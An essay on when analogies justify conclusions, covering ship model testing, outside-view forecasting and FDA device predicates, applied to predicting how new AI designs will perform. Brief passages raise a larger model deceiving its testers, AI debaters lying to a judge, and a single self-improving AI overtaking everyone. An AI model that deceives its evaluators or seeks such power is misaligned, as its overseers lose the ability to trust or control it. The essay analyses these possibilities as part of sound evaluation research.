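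The philosopher John Norton points out in *The Material Theory of Induction* that a causal connection is not enough either, because it can hold in the source system and not in the new one. In fish, living underwater is causally connected with having gills, but whales live underwater and have none. The dark hollows that Galileo saw on the moon look like seas, and water would explain seas there as well as it does on earth, but the hollows are dry. Similarly, knowing exactly how cross-examination exposes lies in court doesn't establish whether it would do so when the witness is a program.

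Dedre Gentner's systematicity principle states that a feature is more likely to carry over if it belongs to a system of connected relations that the two cases share. The principle describes quite well what people infer, as in the comparison of carbon dioxide with water in a bathtub, but it works less well as a standard for what they should infer. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so some simple form of life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is now, so Mars today matches Antarctica more completely. By the systematicity principle, life is therefore more likely there now than it was then. But cold hinders life, so the warmer Mars was probably more suitable for it.

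The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Human committees often defer to whoever speaks first. A committee of AI programs that copied this habit would resemble a human committee more closely but would probably make worse decisions.

The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two requirements for an argument by analogy. The first, prior association, is that the argument must include a clear account of how the shared features produce the result in the source system. The second, potential for generalization, is that nothing known about the new system prevents the same connection from holding there.

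He illustrates them with rectangles and boxes. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. Bartha starts with the proof for rectangles. If the sides are x and y and the perimeter is fixed, then x + y is a constant c. The area is x(c − x), and calculus shows that this is greatest when x = c/2, which makes the sides equal. The proof uses a formula for area, a fixed perimeter and a method for finding the greatest value of a function. Boxes have a formula for volume and can have a fixed surface area, and there is a similar method for functions of two variables. The guess about cubes is therefore a good one, and it is also true. The proof shows that the difference between two dimensions and three does not spoil the argument, even though it sounds essential.

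Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, turns the requirements into a test. The new system must have at least one of the features that matter in the source system, and must not be known to lack any of them. Passing the test shows only that the argument's conclusion is worth investigating. This limit is important for AI because the less anyone knows about an untried design, the fewer relevant features they can know it lacks, and the easier the test is to pass.

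### Norton's case against general criteria

Norton thinks no list of criteria will ever be enough to judge analogies by. He argues that an analogy's support always comes from a particular fact that covers both systems, which he calls the fact of analogy, and that people have to investigate that fact case by case.

In 1610 Galileo reported that bright points appeared on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and later joined it. Mountain tops on earth catch the morning sun in the same way, so he concluded that the moon had mountains. He calculated from the points' distance ahead of the edge that the highest mountains rose about four miles. Norton remarks that the earth was only a convenient example. Galileo could equally have mentioned a person turning towards a lantern, whose nose lights up before the rest of the face. He needed only to know that light travels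 in straight lines and that high, opaque things block it, on the moon as anywhere else.

Engineers treat analogies as facts of this sort and measure how far they hold. When hot gas flows through a cooler pipe, it loses momentum to the walls through friction and also loses heat to them. The engineer Osborne Reynolds proposed in the nineteenth century that the two processes work alike. In modern form his analogy is

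f/8 = St

where f is a number for the friction and St a number for the rate at which heat passes to the walls. Friction is fairly easy to find from the drop in pressure along the pipe, while heat transfer is much harder to measure, so the equation would save a lot of work. According to Norton, nobody tried to decide whether it was a good analogy by weighing likenesses against differences. Engineers took measurements and found that it fails for smooth flow, fails for liquids even when the flow is turbulent, and holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow.

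Bartha accepts this account of Galileo and Reynolds but replies that people often discover the shared fact last. The physicists who compared atoms with tuning forks had no separate reason to think that atoms vibrate like forks, which was the idea they wanted to test. A mathematician can see that the guess about cubes is sensible without knowing the general theorem that covers both squares and cubes. Bartha agrees that when an analogy succeeds, somebody nearly always finds such a fact eventually.

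This dispute matters less once we distinguish between concluding that a new design is worth trying and concluding that it will perform well. A laboratory deciding what to try can use Bartha's test, which supports only the first conclusion. The second requires a fact about the new design as well as the source, as Norton argues.

### Determination rules

The fact that shared features determine a result need not fully explain it. Davies and Russell describe two 1982 Ford Mustangs of the same model, with the same engine and in the same condition. One is worth about $3,500, so the other probably is too. One is red, but that is no reason to think that the other is. The cars are equally alike in both arguments, but people already know that a car's make, model, engine, condition and year more or less fix its price and don't fix its colour.

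Davies and Russell call this kind of background knowledge a determination rule. It has the form

Q = F(P₁, ..., Pₘ)

where Q is the projected property, P₁ to Pₘ are the features that fix it, and F is whatever connects them. If the rule is true and two things agree on every P, they must agree on Q. The argument is then deductive, so the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true.

The inference doesn't require knowing what F is. The owner of the second car can learn its price from the first car without knowing how dealers calculate prices. An owner who had the full formula wouldn't need the first car, just as an engineer who can prove that a chip adds correctly doesn't need the abacus. A determination rule justifies the inference but still relies on the source system to supply the result, so it falls between a bare resemblance and the complete explanation that Yudkowsky wanted.

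Many rules of this kind have exceptions. Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, mentions a traveller who thinks that nationality fixes a person's native language and then meets people from Switzerland, India and Canada. The rule is false as it stands, but it is still useful for guessing what a stranger from an unfamiliar country speaks. Davies proposes a measure called uniformity for how nearly such a rule holds:

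U = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + ... + wₚmₚ) / p

Here p is the number of groups, such as countries, that a person has seen, and each m is the chance that two members of the same group match. Each w is a weight that can give well-sampled groups more importance, and in the simplest case every w is 1.

Suppose a castaway sees a green bird of an unknown species and wonders whether the next bird of that species will be green. The castaway knows ten other species. In nine of them all the birds have the same colour, and in the tenth two birds match only one time in ten. Then U, the average across species of the chance that two birds match, is (9 × 1 + 0.1)/10, or 0.91. If nine-tenths of the birds the castaway had seen belonged to the tenth species, only about a tenth of all same-species pairs would match. The useful figure is 0.91, because the green bird belongs to a new species and most species are uniform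 in colour.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that establishing a determination rule is at least as hard as justifying the original conclusion. Researchers who test drugs on animals do not know every feature that might affect how a drug works, and they run the tests partly to catch reactions that no theory predicts. When Schaumann guessed that meperidine would relieve pain, he did not know which features determine whether a drug does so.

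This objection is correct for most analogies. It is weaker where people can learn what a result depends on before they learn how it depends on those things, as they often can. Few car owners could predict a price from the year and model, but most could name what a buyer will ask about. They learned this from many other cars, so they don't have to work it out again for each sale.

Another difficulty is that a rule can be true but useless. One of Davies and Russell's examples is the rule that a program's input determines its output. This holds for any program that does not use chance, but it supports a prediction only for the identical input. Requiring more shared features makes a rule safer but leaves fewer pairs of things that match, so a rule that requires few features is more useful but harder to defend.

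### A ship and its scale model

Naval architects have the best-known rule of this kind. Until the 1860s they understood little about what slows a ship down and often fitted engines of the wrong power. Experiments alone had not solved the problem. According to Physics Today's *Clippers, yachts and the false promise of the wave line*, the engineer John Scott Russell reported in 1843 that thousands of trials had revealed a new law of physics, by which every speed has its own proper hull shape, whatever the ship's size. The law did not hold up, as the article's title suggests.

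In the 1870s the English engineer William Froude worked out how to predict the resistance of a full-sized ship from that of a small model. The modern version of his method begins with dimensional analysis, which reduces the number of quantities that an engineer has to consider. For a hull of a given shape in deep, calm water, the resistance R depends on the ship's speed V and length L, the density and viscosity of the water, and gravity, which pulls down the waves that the ship raises. (Viscosity is a fluid's resistance to flowing.) That makes six quantities, but their units involve only mass, length and time. Any correct law connecting them can therefore be written with three pure numbers:

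C = F(Fr, Re)

- C = R / (½ρSV²) is the resistance coefficient, where ρ is the density of the water and S is the area of hull under water.
- Fr = V / √(gL) is the Froude number, which compares the ship's motion with gravity and governs the waves. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity.
- Re = VL / ν is the Reynolds number, which compares the ship's motion with viscosity and governs friction. Here ν is the viscosity divided by the density.

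This is a determination rule. Two hulls of the same shape with the same Fr and Re must have the same C, even if nobody can write down F. Bartha cites the philosopher Susan Sterrett, who noted that engineers sometimes have the full equation behind such a comparison and sometimes know only which quantities it contains. Knowing only the quantities is enough here because the model supplies the missing value.

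A ship 100 metres long travelling at 10 metres per second has a Froude number of 10/√(9.81 × 100), and a model of it 4 metres long travelling at 2 metres per second has a Froude number of 2/√(9.81 × 4). Both come to about 0.32, so the model should raise the same pattern of waves as the ship at a smaller scale, with the same coefficient for wave resistance. The ship is 25 times as long, so its underwater area is 25² = 625 times as large, and the square of its speed is 25 times as large. Its wave resistance is therefore 625 × 25 = 25³ = 15,625 times the model's.

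Friction does not follow this rule. In the same water, the ship's Reynolds number is about 1 billion, 125 times the model's, which is about 8 million. To match the ship's Reynolds number, the model would have to be towed at 250 metres per second, and the Froude numbers would then no longer match. Full similarity requires both numbers to match, as TU Delft teaches its engineering students, but a small model in the same water can match only one.

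Froude's solution was to separate the two kinds of resistance. He measured friction on surfaces towed through water, and described the results to the navy in his *Report to the Lords Commissioners of the Admiralty*, dated 1872. With these results he could calculate the friction on a model, subtract it from the total that he measured, scale up the remainder, and add the friction calculated for the ship. For the friction coefficient, Istanbul Technical University gives a formula that an international conference of towing tanks adopted in 1957:

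C_F = 0.075 / (log₁₀ Re − 2)²

This is about 0.0031 for the model and 0.0015 for the ship. Suppose the model has 3.2 square metres of hull under water, both vessels are in fresh water, and the towing carriage measures a total resistance of 40 newtons.

| | Model | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 m | 100 m |
| Speed | 2 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Froude number | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Reynolds number | 8 million | 1 billion |
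| Underwater area | 3.2 m² | 2,000 m² |
| Friction, from the formula | 20 N | 153,000 N |
| Remainder, mostly waves | 40 − 20 = 20 N | 20 × 15,625 = 312,500 N |
| Total | 40 N (measured) | about 466,000 N |

Someone who forgot about viscosity would multiply the whole 40 newtons by 15,625 and predict 625,000 newtons, about a third too much. The model would be just as accurate a copy of the ship and the arithmetic would be correct, but viscosity would be missing from the list of features that determine the result.

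Froude also checked his method on a real ship. According to RINA's *William Froude the father of hydrodynamics*, the first model he tested in his Admiralty-funded tank at Torquay, in 1872, was of the naval sloop HMS *Greyhound*. Scientific American's *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods* reports that he also towed the *Greyhound* herself to find her resistance, and that the result agreed with the method. The U.S. Naval Institute (1907) later attributed the whole usefulness of model tanks to the truth of Froude's law.

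Even this rule is only approximately true. Terziev, Tezdogan and Incecik (2019), in *A geosim analysis of ship resistance decomposition and scale effects*, point out that no law of physics requires resistance to split into two separate parts. Friction and waves affect each other, and the part that Froude scaled up changes somewhat with size. They cite a 2008 study by Raven and colleagues in which the coefficient for wave resistance was up to 20% higher for the full-sized ship. In the example above, a 20% error in the scaled-up part would add about 13% to the total. Towing tank staff allow for such errors using experience and large collections of results from ships at sea. *Scale effects and full scale ship hydrodynamics* (2022) adds that an engineer can still get thousands of different predictions for one ship, depending on the method chosen for each part of the resistance.

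A fuller explanation does not always give a better prediction. Engineers know the equations of fluid flow and can solve them approximately by computer for a full-size ship. At a workshop in 2016, several groups did this for a cargo ship that had also undergone sea trials. Terziev and colleagues report that only three of the groups came within 3% of the measured result. This is a reason not to require an explanation in every case. A tested rule about which features matter, together with one measurement on a scale model, can be a respectable basis for building a ship.

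### What an AI design would need

To use a source system's reliability as evidence for an AI design in this way, the design's proposers would first have to define Q and measure it the same way in both systems. For a ship, Q is a force. For a court, it might be the share of correct verdicts, which is hard to measure because in many trials nobody learns for certain what happened.

They would then need a short list of the features that determine Q. For two programs that argue before a judge, the list might include how much more skilled the arguers are than the judge, whether the judge can check the evidence, and what an arguer loses when caught lying. These are sensible guesses, but nobody has shown that the list is complete, and a single omission can spoil the prediction, as omitting viscosity does for the ship. Some of the features also lack a common scale. A Froude number means the same thing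 for a model ship and a liner, but it is not clear what it would mean for a program to be as independent as a human judge.

In AI, the closest equivalent to testing a model ship in a towing tank is testing a smaller version of the same system. Developers train a series of small language models, measure how well each one predicts text, and use the trend to forecast how well a much larger one will do. The small and large models share nearly everything except size, and developers can check the trend at many sizes. The forecast covers only the property they measured. Other properties may scale differently, as friction does in a towing tank. For example, if a small model is unable to deceive its testers, its honesty is weak evidence that a larger model able to deceive them would be honest.

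Where no strict rule is available, Davies's uniformity suggests counting each kind of earlier design once, like a species of bird, however many copies exist. If a thousand products run on one underlying model, their shared success is closer to one observation than to a thousand.

Davies also gives a testable definition of relevance. A feature is relevant to a result if it belongs to some list of features that determines the result, and the list no longer determines the result when that feature is removed. A list that determines the result may also include irrelevant features, so even a complete list does not show that any particular borrowed feature matters. For an AI design modelled on a court, the natural test is an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of the system to measure how much performance depends on it. If the system answers just as accurately without the opposing advocate,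 then sharing that feature with a court was not a reason to expect accurate answers on those tasks.

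## The view that the record of similar cases is evidence even without a mechanism

Someone can know how similar designs performed without knowing how a new design works or which features determine its performance. Some forecasters think this record is good evidence by itself, and often better than careful reasoning about the new design.

*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) retells a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a small team on a decision-making course for Israeli high schools. Kahneman asked each member how long they would need to prepare a proposal for the Ministry of Education, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member who knew a lot about new curricula to think of comparable projects. The man recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven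 years. He thought this team was probably below average, and the project ended up taking eight years.

The man already knew all this when he guessed 30 months or less. He took the inside view, reasoning from the details of his own project. The outside view ignores most of those details and forecasts from the record of a reference class, which is a set of past cases that the forecaster considers similar. He could not say why curricula take at least seven years, but he didn't need to know why to forecast from the record.

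People planning a project picture the steps they know about, but seldom a resignation or a change of minister, because there are too many possible troubles and each one is unlikely. The results of past projects include the effects of such troubles, even if nobody can list them. More detail may even make a forecast worse because, according to LessWrong's *outside view*, people become more optimistic as they visualise more of a case. On average, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they remembered doing with earlier essays.

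Green and Armstrong describe a 1994 experiment in which 123 people estimated when they would complete a computer assignment. Those asked to recall similar situations were less optimistic and twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted.

The outside view allows some attention to the particular case. In *The outside view*, Collins suggests starting with the forecast from the reference class and adjusting it cautiously for features that really are unusual. The order matters because a person who starts with the details will usually find a reason why the record doesn't apply.

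### Weighting cases by their likeness

Some past cases resemble the new one more than others do. A forecaster can allow for this by giving each case a weight:

ŷ = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + ... + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + ... + sₙ)

Here ŷ is the forecast, each y is the result of a past case, and each s is how similar that case is to the new one.

Suppose a laboratory wants to predict how a new design will score on a test marked out of 100. Three earlier designs scored 10, 40 and 100, and the laboratory gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The forecast is the weighted average, 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 37. Someone who mentions only the admired design that scored 100 in effect gives the other two a weight of zero and predicts 100.

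The three cases also give some idea of how reliable the forecast of 37 is. If the laboratory predicts each old score from the plain average of the other two, it gets 70 for the design that scored 10, 55 for the one that scored 40, and 25 for the one that scored 100. These predictions miss by 50 points on average. The 37 is a better forecast than 100, but it is too uncertain to base a budget on.

The formula does not specify how to choose the weights. An enthusiast who is sure that the new design is most like the admired one might choose weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which would raise the forecast to 85. It is therefore better for people to choose the weights before they know the results.

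Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency relied on a single case when they approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Green and Armstrong report that the officials considered only the British port of Milford Haven, which they thought was the most comparable site. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. The officials may have been right that the sites were similar, but one port's short record was very little evidence about rare accidents.

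The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a theory of choice on a similar sum. In their case-based decision theory, a person remembers past cases and picks the option a with the highest value of

U(a) = s₁u(r₁) + s₂u(r₂) + ... + sₙu(rₙ)

where each r is the result of a remembered case, u is how good that result was, and s is how similar the case is to choosing a now. They meant the theory for situations in which people cannot even list what might happen, let alone give it probabilities.

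Unlike the forecast, this sum is not divided by the total weight, so it is not an average. Suppose the laboratory could instead build a rival design with a single precedent, which scored 60 and has a weight of 0.5. The averages are 60 for the rival and 37 for the original design. But if u is the score, the sums are 30 and 37, so the original design wins because it has more precedents.

The ranking also depends on which score is treated as neutral, counting neither for nor against an option. If the laboratory treats 50 as neutral, the original design's sum is 0.5 × (−40) + 0.3 × (−10) + 0.2 × 50 = −13 and the rival's is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the rival ranks higher. The average is the right method for predicting a score, while the sum describes how people might choose when they remember more about some options than others.

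Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues (2017), in *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable*, tested whether people choose this way. In two experiments, participants chose between gambles that imitated property investments, and the researchers varied the past cases that accompanied each choice. One past case has twice the weight of another if improving its result by 10 makes a person indifferent between two options, while the other's result must improve by 20 to do the same. The choices fitted all but one of the predictions tested. The theory requires each case to contribute independently of the others, but in one test the cases affected one another. People seem to use similarity roughly as the theory describes, but the experiments did not measure whether this leads to good decisions.

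### Tests on conflicts, investments and films

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, tested whether analogies improve predictions when people have to use them systematically. They suspected that people usually stop at the first analogy that supports what they already expect. Their experiment (Green and Armstrong, 2007, *Structured analogies for forecasting*) used eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts and gave experts three to six possible outcomes for each.

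Some of the experts simply predicted what would happen. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and marked which of the possible outcomes was closest to how it had ended. The researchers then followed a fixed rule and predicted the outcome marked for the highest-rated conflict. One expert, for example, compared the takeover with a bank takeover (8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3), so the researchers used the outcome marked for the bank takeover.

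| | Number of forecasts | Correct, averaged over the eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | | 28% |
| Unaided experts | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| Experts with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Experts with two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Unaided experts did hardly better than chance. Forecasts based on structured analogies were more accurate than theirs in seven of the eight conflicts, but the gain varied. In the dam dispute, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for unaided experts. In the takeover, they were right 8% of the time, compared with 0%.

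The 60% figure is the one people are most likely to quote, but it is also the weakest, because it comes from 23 forecasts across eight conflicts. The researchers also did not assign experts to that group, so people who can think of several relevant conflicts from their own lives may simply be better forecasters. Years of experience don't seem to be the explanation, since experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less.

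The difference between 46% and 32% is harder to explain by selection. The researchers counted experts as unaided if they were asked for analogies but couldn't think of any. If these experts had been unusually poor forecasters, counting them as unaided would have made the method look better than it was, but they were right 34% of the time, slightly more often than the other unaided experts.

In 22 cases an expert listed analogies and then made a forecast that contradicted them. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while applying the rule to the same analogies gave the right forecast 45% of the time. The sample is small, but believers in the outside view would expect experts to do worse when they find reasons to set relevant records aside.

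Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all 210 analogies, some of them weighted by similarity. The four methods were right only 39% or 40% of the time. Using each expert's closest analogy and ignoring the rest worked better.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for investments. They studied decisions in private equity, where firms buy stakes in companies that are not on the stock market, and found that a whole reference class did better than a few analogies familiar to the investor. The consulting firm McKinsey describes such an experiment, in which investors forecast an investment they already held by tracing its key steps and milestones from beginning to end, and then took the outside view.

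The two findings may be compatible. Investment returns vary a great deal even among similar companies, so the results of a few remembered deals mostly reflect luck, and memorable deals are probably not typical. In a conflict with only a few possible endings, a close precedent may predict the outcome better than the most common outcome among distant ones. This explanation is a guess, and the experiments differ in too many ways to test it. Still, the differing results mean that nobody can assume the right number of cases in one field is right in another.

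The same researchers also forecast film revenues. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Dan Lovallo explains that people saw only a poster and a description of a line or two, and rated how similar the film was to each of 40 others. The researchers then used those ratings and the other films' revenues to make the forecast. Lovallo and colleagues found that this method was more accurate than regression models, which estimate how much each listed feature of a film adds to its revenue.

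The people who rated the posters did not need a theory of why films succeed. They may have noticed things that matter, such as which audience a film was for, without being able to list them. This is the strongest support for the view, because a judgement of overall likeness did better than an explicit list of features. But all the films were competing for the same kind of customer in the same kind of cinema, so the factors that determined revenue were probably much the same for each.

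A test in retailing was less encouraging. Green and Armstrong cite a 1993 study in which McIntyre, Achabal and Miller used records of similar promotions to forecast the sales of two products during promotions. The forecasts were no more accurate than an expert buyer's. This is a tougher comparison than the one with unaided experts on conflicts, because a buyer who has seen hundreds of promotions is already using a reference class.

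### Medical devices that regulators clear for their likeness

Medical device regulation in the United States has provided a large natural test of arguments from similarity since 1976. A company can bring a moderately risky device to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called its predicate. More than 3,000 devices a year reach the market by this route, known as 510(k), according to RAPS (2023), an association for people who work in regulation.

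*Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) sets out the legal definition. The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics or, if they differ, be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. This definition adds a rule about known differences to the four-line argument from analogy.

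A device that the FDA clears in this way can become the predicate for the next one. Kim compares the result to a game of telephone, in which small changes add up until the latest device works quite differently from its ancestor. A device can also have several predicates that each cover part of what it does. One artificial hip had six that even together did not cover all its functions.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) compares the recall histories of devices and their predicates. It covers Class I recalls, which the FDA reserves for devices with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. Of 156 devices with Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021, 127 had identifiable predicates, and 44% of those 127 had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Compared with matched controls, devices with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class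 I recall (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

A similar device's record can be quite strong evidence about a new device, at least when that record is bad. The record alone doesn't show whether the new device copies a faulty part, comes from the same careless factory, or just belongs to a dangerous type. A forecaster can use the record in any of these cases, which is the appeal of the outside view, but a regulator who wants to prevent the next recall has to find out which one applies.

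A good record is much weaker evidence than a bad one. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Companies had recalled 11.4% of them by the end of 2020, including less serious recalls. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were about 9 percentage points more likely to be recalled, with an interval of 3 to 16 points. But fewer than 1% of devices had predicates with that many ongoing recalls, and about 94% had predicates with none. Most of the recalled devices must therefore have resembled something in apparently good standing.

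Because of that asymmetry, people who recommend a new design for its resemblance to a successful system are relying on the successes in the record, which are less informative than the failures.

The FDA seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In draft guidance, the agency recommends that companies choose a predicate that meets or exceeds expected safety and performance and has had no design-related recall. A company following this advice would have to consider how the predicate has performed as well as how similar it is.

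### AI devices under the same rule

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In Kim's count, 1,195 of 1,247 devices, or 96%, went through 510(k).

Many AI medical devices cleared by the FDA have predicates without any AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) covers devices cleared between 2019 and 2021, and more than a third had a non-AI device as their immediate predicate. The proportion has not changed much. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) reports that devices cleared in 2024 cited 141 different main predicates, of which 91 used AI. In radiology, the AI's task has also often changed along the chain of predicates.

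Kim thinks that similarity of design is the wrong test for a program that learns from data. He cites a study of BERT, a language model that developers often retrain for special purposes such as medical text. The researchers retrained it several times, changing only the random numbers from which its last layer started, and the resulting models could differ in accuracy by tens of percentage points. If near-identical models can differ that much, one company's product may be weak evidence of how another's will perform when the two share only a type of network. Kim also cites a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for radiology, of which 70 were less accurate on data from outside their development. About half lost 5% or less, and a few lost more than 20%.

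The twins do not quite refute the outside view, though. Someone who trained fifty copies would know how widely their accuracy varies, and could forecast the fifty-first with the right amount of doubt. The mistake is to look at one copy and expect the next to match it. The radiology review is also a useful reference class, because a hospital that knows nothing about how a new system works can still expect it to do somewhat worse than its developers reported.

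Research on recalls of AI medical devices suggests that clinical testing provides evidence about performance that similarity to a predicate does not. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled. Of the 182 recall events, 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. After the researchers adjusted for company type, year and medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Nearly all the devices had been judged similar to a predicate, so that similarity probably doesn't explain why some were recalled and others weren't.

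Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found the same pattern in 903 devices, but with less certainty. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one. The ranges around these estimates, about 2% to 17% and 1% to 13%, overlap almost completely. *PROACTIVE-AI*, a computer model for predicting recalls, relies most heavily on the number of patients in a device's clinical trials, but this is only limited confirmation because its developers trained it on the data Lee and colleagues had collected.

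Recalls are also an imperfect measure of whether the AI works. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, traced half of 162 recalls to the design of the software or the device, but the software includes a lot besides the trained model. The 2023 study of predicates concluded that only a few recalls might have affected the AI part. A recall also requires somebody to notice a fault, and a tumour missed by a program is harder to notice than a broken artificial hip.

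Companies have recalled only about one AI device in twenty, which a supporter of the 510(k) route could cite in its favour. But likeness to earlier devices can't be the only reason for that record, since companies must also provide performance testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. (Kim describes the route as having no testing requirements, which seems too strong.) The absence of a recall also doesn't prove that a device benefits patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device authorised by December 2025. They found registered trials for 34, and only three of the 1,357 had results on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

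### The quarrel over choosing a reference class

All these tests compare things of roughly the same kind, such as films with films. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Outside View's Domain*, accepts the outside view for such cases but thinks it fails when the new thing has different causes from the old ones. His example is Plato's argument that waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, so by analogy the living must come from the dead, and souls must survive. Yudkowsky imagines an opponent replying that a candle burns down, goes out and doesn't light itself again the next day, and Plato answering that life obviously belongs with cyclical processes. Each has a reference class, and neither can use the outside view to show that the other's is wrong.

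In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky explains when he would use the inside view and when he would use the outside view. He would use the inside view for the first moon rocket, because engineers who understand every part precisely can calculate its path. He would use the outside view to predict when people will finish writing a textbook or doing their Christmas shopping, because the same sorts of delay keep recurring and planners keep ignoring them. For something really new, he thinks neither works well. The best anyone can do is imagine the causes at work and, when the reasons mostly point one way, draw a loose conclusion such as "this should speed up", without putting a number on it.

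His test is whether a trend continues when its cause changes. The power of computer chips had grown steadily for decades, so in 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015. But that trend was produced by human engineers thinking at human speed. If machines that think a million times faster took over the engineering, he would expect progress to speed up, no matter how long the old trend had lasted.

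Hanson added the arrival of animal brains to his three earlier cases and estimated from the pattern that, after the next such jump in growth, the economy would double every week to a month. He gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about precedents for a small group, or a single AI, that improves its own tools so fast that it overtakes everyone else. Hanson's nearest example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who planned in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without overtaking everyone else. Yudkowsky thought the human brain was a better precedent, and humans did take over. Someone else could class the idea with prophecies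 of a new age, which have a poor record. Yudkowsky has called this trading of competing comparisons "reference class tennis".

Hanson replied that reasoning from the inside is worse, because Yudkowsky was relying on concepts he had worked out himself, which few other analysts had adopted and nobody had tried on a wide range of events. One of Yudkowsky's readers quoted an earlier post in which Hanson wrote that most, perhaps all, ways of overcoming bias let an outside view overrule an inside one. The disagreement mattered because Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

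Hanson's worry has some experimental support, since the experts who overruled their own analogies made poor predictions. But they were predicting conflicts between people, and history has many examples of those. Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to think of a historical case in which the two methods gave conflicting answers and the underlying causes had really changed. His dialogue ends with Plato suggesting that two people arguing about mechanisms may only be agreeing on a mistake. Neither method led to a good forecast of how AI would arrive. Hanson expected computer copies of human brains to come before hand-coded AI, and Yudkowsky expected the reverse, but neural networks that learn from data have advanced far beyond both.

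The medical devices could provide a better test than either man had. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI device's recalls should be much easier to predict from its predicate's recalls when the predicate is also an AI device than when it is conventional. If recalls are equally predictable from both kinds of predicate, a change of mechanism matters less than he thinks.

Yudkowsky's rule is the safer one for a new AI design, but a forecaster who follows it can still use a reference class. If a company models an AI system on a court, earlier programs modelled on human institutions, including those their makers quietly dropped, are a better class than the obvious one, courts, which differ from the system in almost everything that produces their verdicts. The earlier programs share more of the causes that will determine the new system's performance, and their results can be measured on the same scale.

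There will still be several reasonable classes of similar cases, and people with a stake in the answer will prefer the one that favors them. They can limit this bias by agreeing on the classes before anyone looks up the results, then publishing the forecast from each. The choice of class hardly matters if the forecasts are 35 and 40, but if they are 5 and 90, the record isn't enough to answer the question, and someone will have to build a prototype and measure its performance.

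## The view that systems proven by evolution or history pass on part of their success

Someone who models an AI system on a court might object to a forecast based on earlier programs of that kind. Courts have survived centuries of bribes, wars and clever litigants, and an institution that lasts so long probably contains solutions to problems that nobody ever wrote down. Evolution has tested brains for far longer. A designer who copies such a system may get many solutions at once, including some that nobody knows are there, instead of having to find them one at a time.

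On this view, not knowing how a system works can be a reason to copy it closely. Someone who doesn't know which feature of a court keeps its verdicts honest takes a risk by leaving any feature out. Yudkowsky disagrees, and thinks that not knowing how a design works is a reason to expect little of it.

### What brains might pass on

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes the biological version of this argument. Humans, the only known agents with general intelligence, cope well with unfamiliar conditions, explore fairly safely, understand what other people mean, and cooperate. The paper attributes this partly to evolution, which shaped the brain so that it strongly constrains behaviour and lets people learn from a society and take part in it. If researchers found out what those constraints are and how the brain implements them, they might be able to build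 them into AI.

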